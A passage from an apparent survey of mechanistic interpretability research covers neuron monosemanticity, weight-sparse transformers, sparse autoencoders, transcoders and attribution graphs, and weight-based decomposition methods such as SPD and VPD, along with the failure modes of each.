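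For language models he relies on surveys of many neurons. His preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate *poles*. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In GPT-2 XL, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. The tools and the standard for a good explanation have changed since then, and thezvi warns against reading the figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90% on the same test.

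Cammarata attributes many of the remaining mixtures to what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron branches out during training from its original meaning into related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He would count this as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. Superposition, by contrast, would combine meanings because they seldom occur together, whether or not they are related.

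The dispute is partly about when several meanings count as one. The cat and the car share a property that anyone can check for in a new image, but the letters "iy" and the phrase "do it yourself" are linked only by a chain of associations, and a long enough chain could connect almost anything. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. A fairer test would set in advance how much of a neuron's activity one description must predict on new text. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical paper.

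Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something different when another neuron is also active, so knowing what each neuron responds to would not be enough to know what they do together.

### Training a network to have clean units

Cammarata believes that ordinary networks already have interpretable units. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained small transformers on Python code so that each neuron had only a few connections. After each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer until only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero, both inside the blocks and where blocks read from and write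 to the residual stream.

Limiting the number of nonzero weights makes more of the architecture's axes meaningful. In an ordinary model, we can rotate the coordinates of the residual stream and compensate in the matrices that read them. If those matrices are almost entirely zeros, compensating would fill in most of the zeros and break the limit. A feature is therefore more likely to occupy a single coordinate of the stream, which Gao and colleagues call a residual channel. They count neurons, attention channels, and reads from and writes to residual channels as nodes, and each nonzero weight as an edge.

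To measure the benefit, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, the model has to choose between ".add" and "+=" after a variable, depending on whether the program defined it as a set or a string. For each task, they learned a mask that mean-ablates as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss on the task below a target. The circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Removing the circuit's few nodes from the intact sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task.

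Dense models might still have equally compact circuits, despite the 16-fold difference. Many of the nodes are residual and attention channels, and there is little reason to expect a dense model to use those coordinates one at a time. If its circuit is compact along other directions, this comparison would miss it.

The simplest circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the matching quotation mark. In Python, a bracket and the quotation mark that opens a string can form a single token, either (" or ('. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to these tokens. One is positive for both, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for the double quote and negative for the single quote. Each neuron's output goes into its own residual channel.

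The second step happens in one attention head in layer 10. A head computes where to attend by multiplying a *query* from the current position by a *key* from each earlier position, and then copies a *value* from the positions it attends to. Here the query at the last token is always positive. The key comes from the channel that detects an opening quote, so the head attends to the position where the string began. The value comes from the channel that distinguishes the two kinds of quote. If the value is positive, the model predicts a double quote, and if it is negative, a single quote.

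The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues hope that with so few connections, researchers could eventually trace a circuit without choosing a task first. They also found that only some of the nodes keep the same meaning over all the training data.

Another circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. If the average is high enough, the model predicts two closing brackets. A nested list of 40 tokens with two opening brackets has an average of 0.05, the same as a flat list of 20 tokens with one, so a model that uses this circuit should make mistakes on long nested lists. The complete, unpruned model did make them, and so did dense models of similar ability. These mistakes are better evidence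 for the circuit than a high faithfulness score, because they occurred on inputs that weren't used to find it.

Gao and colleagues consider weight-sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best models. For a network of a given size, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits simpler but the model worse at predicting text. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and predicts text better. Even so, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

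To apply the method to an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it. A pair of learned maps, which they call a *bridge*, translates activations between the two models before each attention block and each MLP block. Training penalises translation errors. It also runs hybrids that switch from one model to the other at a bridge, and penalises differences between their predictions and the dense model's. Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. The approach also loses much of the appeal of using the architecture's own units, because it requires a second model and the translation is only approximate. They note that each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations.

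### Readable circuits that differ from the model

In February 2026, a researcher repeated the work on models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and for a simplified version of the indirect-object task. For predicting question marks, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the margin was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but the researcher tested whether they matched what the unpruned models did and found several reasons to doubt it.

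Pruning can evidently create a behaviour as well as isolate one, through the choice of which nodes to remove. The clearest example is a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would have learned this rule from ordinary stories, yet pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.

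Pruning also changed the roles of individual nodes. One node was active on male names in the original model but on female names, with the opposite sign, after pruning. In one pronoun circuit, the original attention head attended strongly to the name, while the pruned head attended equally to every word. The pruned head still worked because the only values left to copy were ones that respond to names. Someone who correctly understood the pruned circuit would therefore be wrong about how the original model works.

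Another test used prompts about two people. For example, a man is at a store and a woman urges him to do something, so the next word should be "him". The two people in the pruning prompts always had different genders, so a circuit could either look up the first person's gender or use the shortcut of taking the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right on 89% of such prompts and on 81% of prompts where both people had the same gender, so it cannot have relied only on the shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits used only the shortcut and were almost always wrong when the genders matched.

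These results count against the pruning method more than against training with sparse weights. The replication also used zero ablation, because it gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, which may have been more faithful. One proposed remedy comes from work on dividing up a network's weights. Instead of ablating everything outside the circuit at once, researchers ablate random subsets of it, or subsets that an adversary chooses to do the most damage. If a circuit works only because the effects of many ablations cancel out, ablating some of these subsets should reveal this. The adversary needs limits, however, or it can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise.

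Arora and colleagues also mean-ablate everything outside the circuit together, so their neuron circuits could have the same weakness. The risk is probably smaller, because RelP ranks neurons individually rather than searching for the combination with the best score.

### Single weights

One way to avoid these problems is to change a single weight and leave the rest of the network intact. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this without choosing a task beforehand. They set one nonzero weight in an MLP block to zero, ran the model on a large sample of text, and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short programs meant to pick out those places, for example by selecting every word that follows a quotation mark.

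The test of a program is whether the weight matters at the places the program picks out and nowhere else. Suppose the model's loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. Restoring the weight only at the places the program picks out lowers the loss to 2.001, which undoes 90% of the damage. Restoring it only at the other places lowers the loss to 2.008, which undoes 20%. The program's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim require a score of at least 0.75 and reject programs that pick out more than half of all places. Their stricter, "robust" measure requires the average score to pass reliably over ten further samples of text.

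| Model and training text | Passes on one new sample | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, varied text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on simple stories, because they also share an architecture. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss passed the robust test. One such weight matters mainly around words for speech, such as "called" and "shouted".

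A passing program describes when a weight matters, but not what the weight contributes in those cases or which other weights it works with. Most nonzero weights fail the robust test even in the sparse models. Some of them may still have a clear function that needs a longer program to describe, or that another weight can take over when a researcher removes the first.

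## Features as learned directions in activation space

If a network stores its features in superposition, most of them must be directions that involve many neurons. When only a few features are present on any one input, researchers can use this sparsity to find the directions.

In the example of five features stored as arrows in two dimensions, we can number the arrows around the circle, so that arrow 2 lies between arrows 1 and 3. An activation vector of length 1 along arrow 2 could mean that feature 2 is on at strength 1, or that features 1 and 3 are both on at strength 1.62, because those two arrows then add up to the same vector. If features seldom occur together, the description with one active feature is much more likely to be right. Over many inputs, most activation vectors will then lie along one of the five arrows, and only a dictionary with these five directions can describe each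 of those vectors with a single entry. A search for the sparsest accurate description should therefore find the network's own features, without anyone having to name a behaviour or a concept first.

Like superposition, the search works only if features seldom occur together. When features 1 and 3 are both on, the sparsest description wrongly lists feature 2 instead.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list f of latent activations, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of x:

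f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets most of the latents to zero. Each column of the matrix W_dec is one latent's direction, so x̂ is a sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant vector. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

where the first term is the reconstruction error and S(f) is larger when f is less sparse. The coefficient λ sets the price of activity. If turning on another latent would reduce the squared error by 0.5 and raise S by 1, it is worth doing only when λ is below 0.5. Early SAEs used the sum of the latent activations as S, which had the side effect of shrinking them. TopK SAEs do without the penalty and keep only the k largest activations on each input.

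The researcher also chooses the number of latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small's residual stream, with the same λ and between 768 and 98,304 latents. The largest SAE had 128 times as many latents as the smallest but used a similar number per token (about 44, compared with about 35), and its squared error was 1.14, compared with 2.72. The error was still falling at the largest size, so it did not indicate how large the dictionary should be.

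In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt 2026) recounts that some latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. Forcing a latent for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum activation changed the model's advice on getting to a nearby shop from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". For most latents, a language model writes the label by reading the texts that activate the latent and describing what they have in common. A label scores well if it predicts when the latent will activate on new text. Joshi and colleagues point out that a high score does not confirm what the latent does in the network, and that labels can score highly even for random structure.

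### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes what is present at one place in the network, but not how an MLP block turns some features into others. Because an SAE direction usually involves many neurons, following a latent through the block would mean following all those neurons and their nonlinear functions. A *transcoder* instead learns to imitate the block. It reads the block's input x and predicts the block's output. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives the loss as

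‖x̂ − MLP(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is now the predicted output and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latent activations.

The direct effect of one latent on a later one is then the first latent's activation multiplied by the dot product of the direction it writes and the direction the second latent reads. If the activation is 4 and the dot product is 0.5, the first latent adds 2 to the second one's input. The dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on interpretability and fidelity, although both lose some of the information the model uses.

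In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used *cross-layer transcoders*, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They replaced all the MLP blocks in an 18-layer model with one transcoder of 10 million latents. The resulting model had the same most likely next token as the original on about half of a set of prompts that excluded easy cases.

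To study a single prompt, researchers freeze the attention weightings and normalisation factors at their values from the original run and add back the transcoder's error at each layer. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

An *attribution graph* shows how the latents in this adjusted model lead to one output. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the candidate outputs, and its edges are direct effects of the kind just calculated. Removing the least influential nodes leaves a graph with about a tenth as many nodes, which explains about 20% less of the behaviour. This smaller graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

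Ameisen and colleagues therefore group latents by hand into *supernodes*. The model continues one of their prompts, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG)". Three latents respond to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation, but only the word's first letter matters here, so they group the three into one node. In a graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan, they include a latent that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" in the Jordan supernode because of what it does on this prompt.

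They tried to automate the grouping, which they call "inherently somewhat subjective", but found no method that produced all the groups they needed. Training determines the latents, but people decide how to group them into the boxes of the final diagram, and they could group the same latents differently for another prompt.

Freezing attention also leaves out part of the circuit. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" comes from the earlier mention, but not that a head attended there because the preceding word was also "Aunt".

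### Are the latents complete and atomic?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find the network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by *stitching*, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error increases, the smaller SAE already had that information and the stitched SAE counts it twice.

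Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, largely predicted the result. In GPT-2 small, adding latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error. Leask and colleagues call these *novel* latents and the others *reconstruction* latents. Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest one, and adding them all to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", for which the smallest SAE had no similar latent.

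A reconstruction latent can replace the latents it is related to in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues turned one SAE into the next size up in small steps by adding the novel latents and then swapping groups of related ones, and the error fell on average throughout. The same procedure worked on two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, but the best cutoff there was 0.4. The cutoff between new latents and variants of old ones therefore has to be set separately for each model.

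Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE could learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

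Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 decoder directions of an existing one. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and replacing each meta-latent with the nearest latent from that SAE made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

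This is good evidence that many latents in large SAEs are not atomic, but it does not show that the meta-latents are atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the unexplained part could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The decomposition also does not show that the network computes "Einstein" from the meta-latents.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features, and advise trying several sizes to see which suits the task. When they used single latents to classify text in eight datasets, the effect of size varied by dataset. Larger SAEs tended to do worse at removing one concept without disturbing others, though not with every increase in size. They studied only two models and no very large SAEs, and they offer no rule for choosing the size beforehand.

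### Splitting, absorption and repeatability

In *feature splitting*, a broad latent in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger SAE. In one early example, a latent for base64 text (data encoded as characters) split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a latent that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku say "during". They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with that word, but no latent was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had even narrower latents.

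*Absorption* leaves gaps in what a general latent responds to. A text about algebra is also about mathematics, so separate latents for the two would both have to be active. If the algebra latent's direction includes the mathematics direction, that latent can represent both on its own, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The mathematics latent then responds to mathematics except algebra. A latent's scope therefore depends on which other latents are in the dictionary, and the examples that activate it don't show which cases are missing.

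In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how common such gaps are. They had a language model write new texts similar to a latent's activating examples, and counted how many activated the latent. In an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of a sample of the texts that failed to activate their latent indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples. Poor sensitivity was therefore uncommon among the latents tested, but the test excluded about four-fifths of the sampled latents, including some that were rarely active. In all seven SAE designs compared, average sensitivity fell as the SAEs got wider.

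If there were one right dictionary, retraining an SAE from different random starting values should produce the same latents. Leask and colleagues report some relevant evidence, though not as a test of random seeds. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. At that threshold, only 57% of the latents in a 1,536-latent SAE had a counterpart in a 768-latent one, so changing the size made much more difference than training another SAE of the same size. The threshold is lenient, since a similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees and several latents can share one counterpart. The latents also vary with the training text.

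### Features that are not single directions

Splitting and absorption concern which directions an SAE learns. Another objection is that some features are not single directions. Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) found a group of SAE latents in GPT-2 that together reconstruct the names of the days of the week as points on a circle.

Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, about 51 degrees apart, with Monday at 0 degrees. Tuesday and Sunday then have the same horizontal coordinate, 0.62, so that coordinate alone doesn't always identify the day. Moving forward three days from any day is a rotation of 154 degrees. Seven latents could reproduce the seven points, but someone who treated the latents as separate parts would miss the order of the days and the rotation.

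Numbers raise a similar problem. Kantamneni and Tegmark found small subspaces that track a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only these subspaces preserved much of a model's ability to add. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 + 59, and instead found latents active only under narrow conditions, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, or a sum of about 92. They think both descriptions capture much the same method, and acknowledge that theirs may not be the most economical. But they also found important latents for numbers beginning with 9 or 95, which the periodic description does not cover.

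Olah (2025) suggests in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that many separate latents may approximate a curved feature accurately, making the explanation more complicated but not false. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a tool for prediction, but it helps less with individuation because it does not settle whether the days of the week are one feature or seven.

### Features and computational primitives

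Researchers often describe features as the primitives of the network's algorithm, like the variables and operations in a program, but even a correct list of directions may not reveal them. The clearest example is a small network that adds two numbers a and b and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number, as when adding hours on a clock. It represents each number by sines and cosines at several frequencies w. Researchers have explained its MLP block in three ways.

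First, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) checked every possible input and found that the block in effect multiplies these values together. This works because

cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

They did not explain how neurons that only take weighted sums and apply ReLU could multiply. A later hypothesis was that the block approximates two squares by joined straight lines and subtracts one from the other, since

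xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

*Modular Addition Without Black-boxes* later found that the block approximates a trigonometric integral whose value is the required answer. A sum over neurons can approximate this integral just as the total area of narrow rectangles approximates the area under a curve.

All three explanations start from the same sines and cosines and have the same account of what the block achieves. They differ on whether the intermediate steps are products, squares or pieces of an integral. The network was small enough to check exhaustively, which is impossible for a language model.

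Latents can be useful without being primitives. With nine latents for coloured shapes, a researcher can check the model's behaviour on nine kinds of input instead of on every image. For facts that a model has memorised, such as celebrities' birthdays, one latent per fact may be the right level of detail. But such latents can mislead researchers about how the model will behave on new inputs. A network that handles colour and shape separately might correctly process a combination it has never seen, and a dictionary of known combinations would give no reason to expect this.

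### Circuits that skip steps

Transcoders are more exposed to this problem than SAEs, because they stand in for part of the computation. Olah demonstrated this with a layer that computes absolute values, which takes two ReLU neurons for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs found almost exactly this solution. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a special latent for it, although the original layer treated that input like any other. Olah describes the work as very preliminary, but the example shows that a transcoder can produce accurate outputs without learning the right mechanism.

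*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, describes a more systematic failure. The researchers built a network by hand to compute "exactly one of a and b is true, and exactly one of c and d is true". Its inputs are +1 for true and −1 for false. Four neurons in the first layer compute

ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1)

If the two inputs to a pair of neurons differ, exactly one of those neurons is on, with an activation of 1. The second layer adds the activations of all four neurons, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it is on only if the inputs differ within both pairs. The correct circuit therefore has two steps.

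The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Eight first-layer latents formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. Four activated on the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the other four activated when a pair had equal values. A separate transcoder for each layer recovered the intermediate step.

Although the lookup table gives the right answer for all 16 inputs, it leads to a wrong prediction about an intervention. Blocking the intermediate results from reaching the second layer stops the original network from producing the right answer, but according to the transcoder's circuit, it should make no difference.

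The training loss encourages this shortcut. The penalty for an active latent depends on the length of all its output vectors joined together. A latent that writes vectors of length 1 to two layers has a joint length of √2, or about 1.41, while two latents that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 2. Letting an active early latent write to later layers too therefore adds less to the penalty than activating separate latents for those layers.

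Cross-layer transcoders have this freedom so that they can merge latents that repeat across layers. When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, one graph contained a chain of seven latents that all stood for Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder merged them into latents in the first layer. In the graphs for one prompt, it shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But merging can also remove real steps, and here it hid an interaction in which latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other.

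Real language models show signs of the same bias. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, the two methods gave different accounts of how the model continues a standard software licence with the word "sell". The separate transcoders found latents for lists of present-tense verbs, and these latents also affected the model's output on a newly invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent latents and suggested pure memorisation. Nobody knows the true circuit in these models, so the separate transcoders may have added a step that does not exist.

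### Useful dictionaries and newer designs

Defenders of dictionaries usually argue that they can be useful without being unique. Researchers can use attribution graphs to make predictions and test them in the original model. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one latent's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first. For 36 + 59, they reversed the latents for the final 6, and Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as predicted from the graph, because a separate path carries the approximate size of the sum. The new final digit, 8, is the final digit of 9 + 9. But when they reversed the latents for the final 9, Haiku answered 91, while the same reasoning would predict 92.

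Other results are less encouraging. Ronge and colleagues reproduced basic feature extraction and steering with public SAEs for Llama 3.1, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. They also struggled to distinguish latents with similar themes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that in Marks and colleagues' influential study of circuits built from SAE latents, the circuits they actually interpreted had a faithfulness of just 0.21. A dictionary may therefore be good enough for finding hypotheses but a poor basis for saying what a circuit contains.

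Newer designs try to fix particular faults. To address splitting and absorption, Ameisen and colleagues suggest dictionaries that contain both broad and narrow latents, and mention "Matryoshka" SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, as a possible approach. For transcoders that use the wrong mechanism, Olah added a penalty for responding to small input changes differently from the original layer. This removed the special latent in his example, though some of the others remained slightly off. An obvious remedy for the skipped steps is to penalize each of a latent's output vectors separately, but this made little difference to how active latents were spread over the layers in an informal trial on Qwen 3 models.

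*Crosscoders* learn one dictionary for several layers to avoid finding the same feature separately in each. On an 18-layer model, one version reconstructed activations better than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents. But *fmxcoders*, which proposes a modified design, reports that in standard crosscoders only one or two layers, on average, effectively drive each latent. Most of these latents respond to surface patterns such as digits, while those that draw on several layers correspond to concepts such as US states.

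Of the newer approaches, only *sparse shift autoencoders* (Joshi and colleagues) come with a proof that their latents are unique. They learn from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. Under the method's assumptions, there is only one solution for the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. The guarantee covers only distinctions present in the pairs, so if sentiment and topic always change together, the method cannot separate them.

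## Parts as components of the weights

A dictionary of activations can reproduce a network's outputs and still misdescribe how the network computes them, as some transcoders do. The network computes using its weights and nonlinear functions. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) therefore look for the network's mechanisms among pieces of its weights.

The full list of a network's weights is a vector. Training changes this vector, so whatever the network has learned must be in it. A part is another vector of the same length, and the parts add up to the original. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue across several neurons in different layers. A single part can hold this fact by having nonzero entries for all the weights involved. Subtracting that part from the weights should change the output when the network uses the fact and make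 no difference when it doesn't.

The original architecture can run any combination of such pieces as its weights, whereas a transcoder may compute things in ways that architecture could not. Researchers can also use pieces of weights to describe attention and MLP blocks in the same terms.

### Four criteria

There are countless ways to write a vector as a sum. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, narrow them down with four criteria:

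- the pieces add up to the original weights;
- the network needs only a few of them on any one input;
- the unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output;
- each piece is simple.

Without the last criterion, the whole network could count as a single piece. The third criterion excludes pieces invented to fit the training texts. Someone could make a separate piece for each text, tuned to give the right output by itself, and add one more to make the pieces sum to the network's weights. Each text would then need only one piece, and removing all the others together would do no harm. But the pieces would have nothing to do with how the network works, and leaving a random half of the unneeded ones in place would ruin the output.

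In practice, researchers divide each weight matrix W into outer products of two vectors:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one matrix. Given an input x, it outputs the vector u multiplied by a single number, the dot product v·x. For example, the matrix with rows (3, −1) and (3, 1) is the sum of two such terms, with u₁ = (1, 2), v₁ = (1, 1), u₂ = (2, 1) and v₂ = (1, −1).

| Input x | Output of piece 1 | Output of piece 2 | Full output Wx |
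|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (0, 0) | (2, 4) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 3) |

We can drop piece 2 on the first input but not on the second, and we need both pieces on the third. In a full network, a piece may also be unneeded because a later step discards its output, for example when a ReLU neuron stays off with or without it. The pieces can outnumber the rows and columns, which allows superposition.

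The same matrix is also the sum of its two columns, with u₁ = (3, 3), v₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−1, 1) and v₂ = (0, 1). These pieces are equally simple and also add up exactly to the matrix, but both are needed for each of the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). The criteria favour the first division if the network only receives those two inputs, and the columns if it only receives (1, 0) and (0, 1). The right pieces therefore depend on the data as well as the weights.

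### Description length

Braun and colleagues base their criteria on the principle of *minimum description length*, according to which the best description of data is the shortest one. A neuron-by-neuron description of a network is accurate but needlessly long, and many neurons are polysemantic. On this view, the best division of a network gives the shortest description of the mechanisms the network uses on each input.

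Such an account gets longer with the number of pieces it mentions and the complexity of each one. In the example above, treating the whole matrix as one piece means describing a rank-two matrix for every input. With the first division, one rank-one piece is enough for (1, 1) and another for (1, −1). The pieces must add up to the original weights so that the short description still describes the network itself.

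### From whole weight vectors to rank-one pieces

Braun and colleagues introduced *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), which splits a network's weights into pieces, in January 2025. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each piece contributes to the output, keeps the k pieces with the highest estimates, and trains their sum to match the original network's output. Other terms in the loss push the sum of all the pieces towards the original weights and penalise pieces that span many ranks or layers. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with only small errors. One computed more functions than it had neurons, and another spread its functions over several layers.

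APD does not scale well, because every piece is as large as the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, add that it works only for a narrow range of k, which nobody knows in advance for a real model, and that gradient estimates are often poor. Their replacement from June 2025, SPD, uses rank-one pieces that each belong to a single matrix and leaves the grouping for later. It also trains a function to predict each piece's *causal importance* g on each input, from 0 for removable to 1 for necessary. During training, SPD multiplies each piece by a mask

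m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, and penalises any change in the output. A piece with g = 1 always keeps its full strength. A piece with g = 0 can end up at any strength from none to full, and one with g = 0.4 at any strength from 0.4 upwards. A penalty on g encourages the function to mark as many pieces as possible as removable. SPD found the right mechanisms in toy models that APD struggled with.

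Random masks seldom include the most damaging combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without an adversary, they could still find masks that made the output worse than random guessing. Their 2026 method, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), therefore also trains against masks chosen to do the most damage. When they test a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts. This is to keep it from exploiting noise, for instance by removing only the unused pieces whose small effects are negative.

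VPD has a further penalty meant to separate mechanisms that share a rank-one piece. Such a piece may serve one function when v·x is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. The penalty grows roughly as s · log₂ s, where s is the number of tokens in a batch on which the piece is needed. For a piece needed on 512 tokens, this is 512 × 9 = 4,608. Splitting it into two pieces, each needed on 256 tokens, reduces the total to 2 × 256 × 8 = 4,096.

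Bushnaq and colleagues count it as an advantage that removing weights avoids the choice between zero, mean and resampling ablation. But removing a rank-one piece is equivalent to setting v·x to zero, so this is still zero ablation of a learned direction. The stronger safeguard is the requirement that every partial removal also preserve the output.

### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters and applied VPD to it. They divided all 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding and unembedding matrices. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces and needed an average of 205 for each token.

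The pieces add up to the original weights almost exactly. With all of them active, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the pieces marked as having any importance raised the loss to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The pieces also only partly met the criterion of removal in any combination. An adversary that improved its masks over 20 steps moved the output distribution by a KL divergence of 0.83, and one with 160 steps moved it by 25. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how robust a decomposition should be.

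VPD was compared with transcoders by replacing all four MLP blocks at once and measuring the increase in loss. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, under all three ways of counting the parts. However, VPD had been trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained on each layer's activations. VPD no longer had a clear lead when the transcoders were also trained on the final output. One such transcoder, with 16 active latents per layer, raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

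Those transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained in. Those trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by about 3 when each one received activations containing the errors of earlier ones. VPD raised the loss by between about 0.32 and 0.42 in every test, which is some evidence that its pieces depend less on compensating for particular errors.

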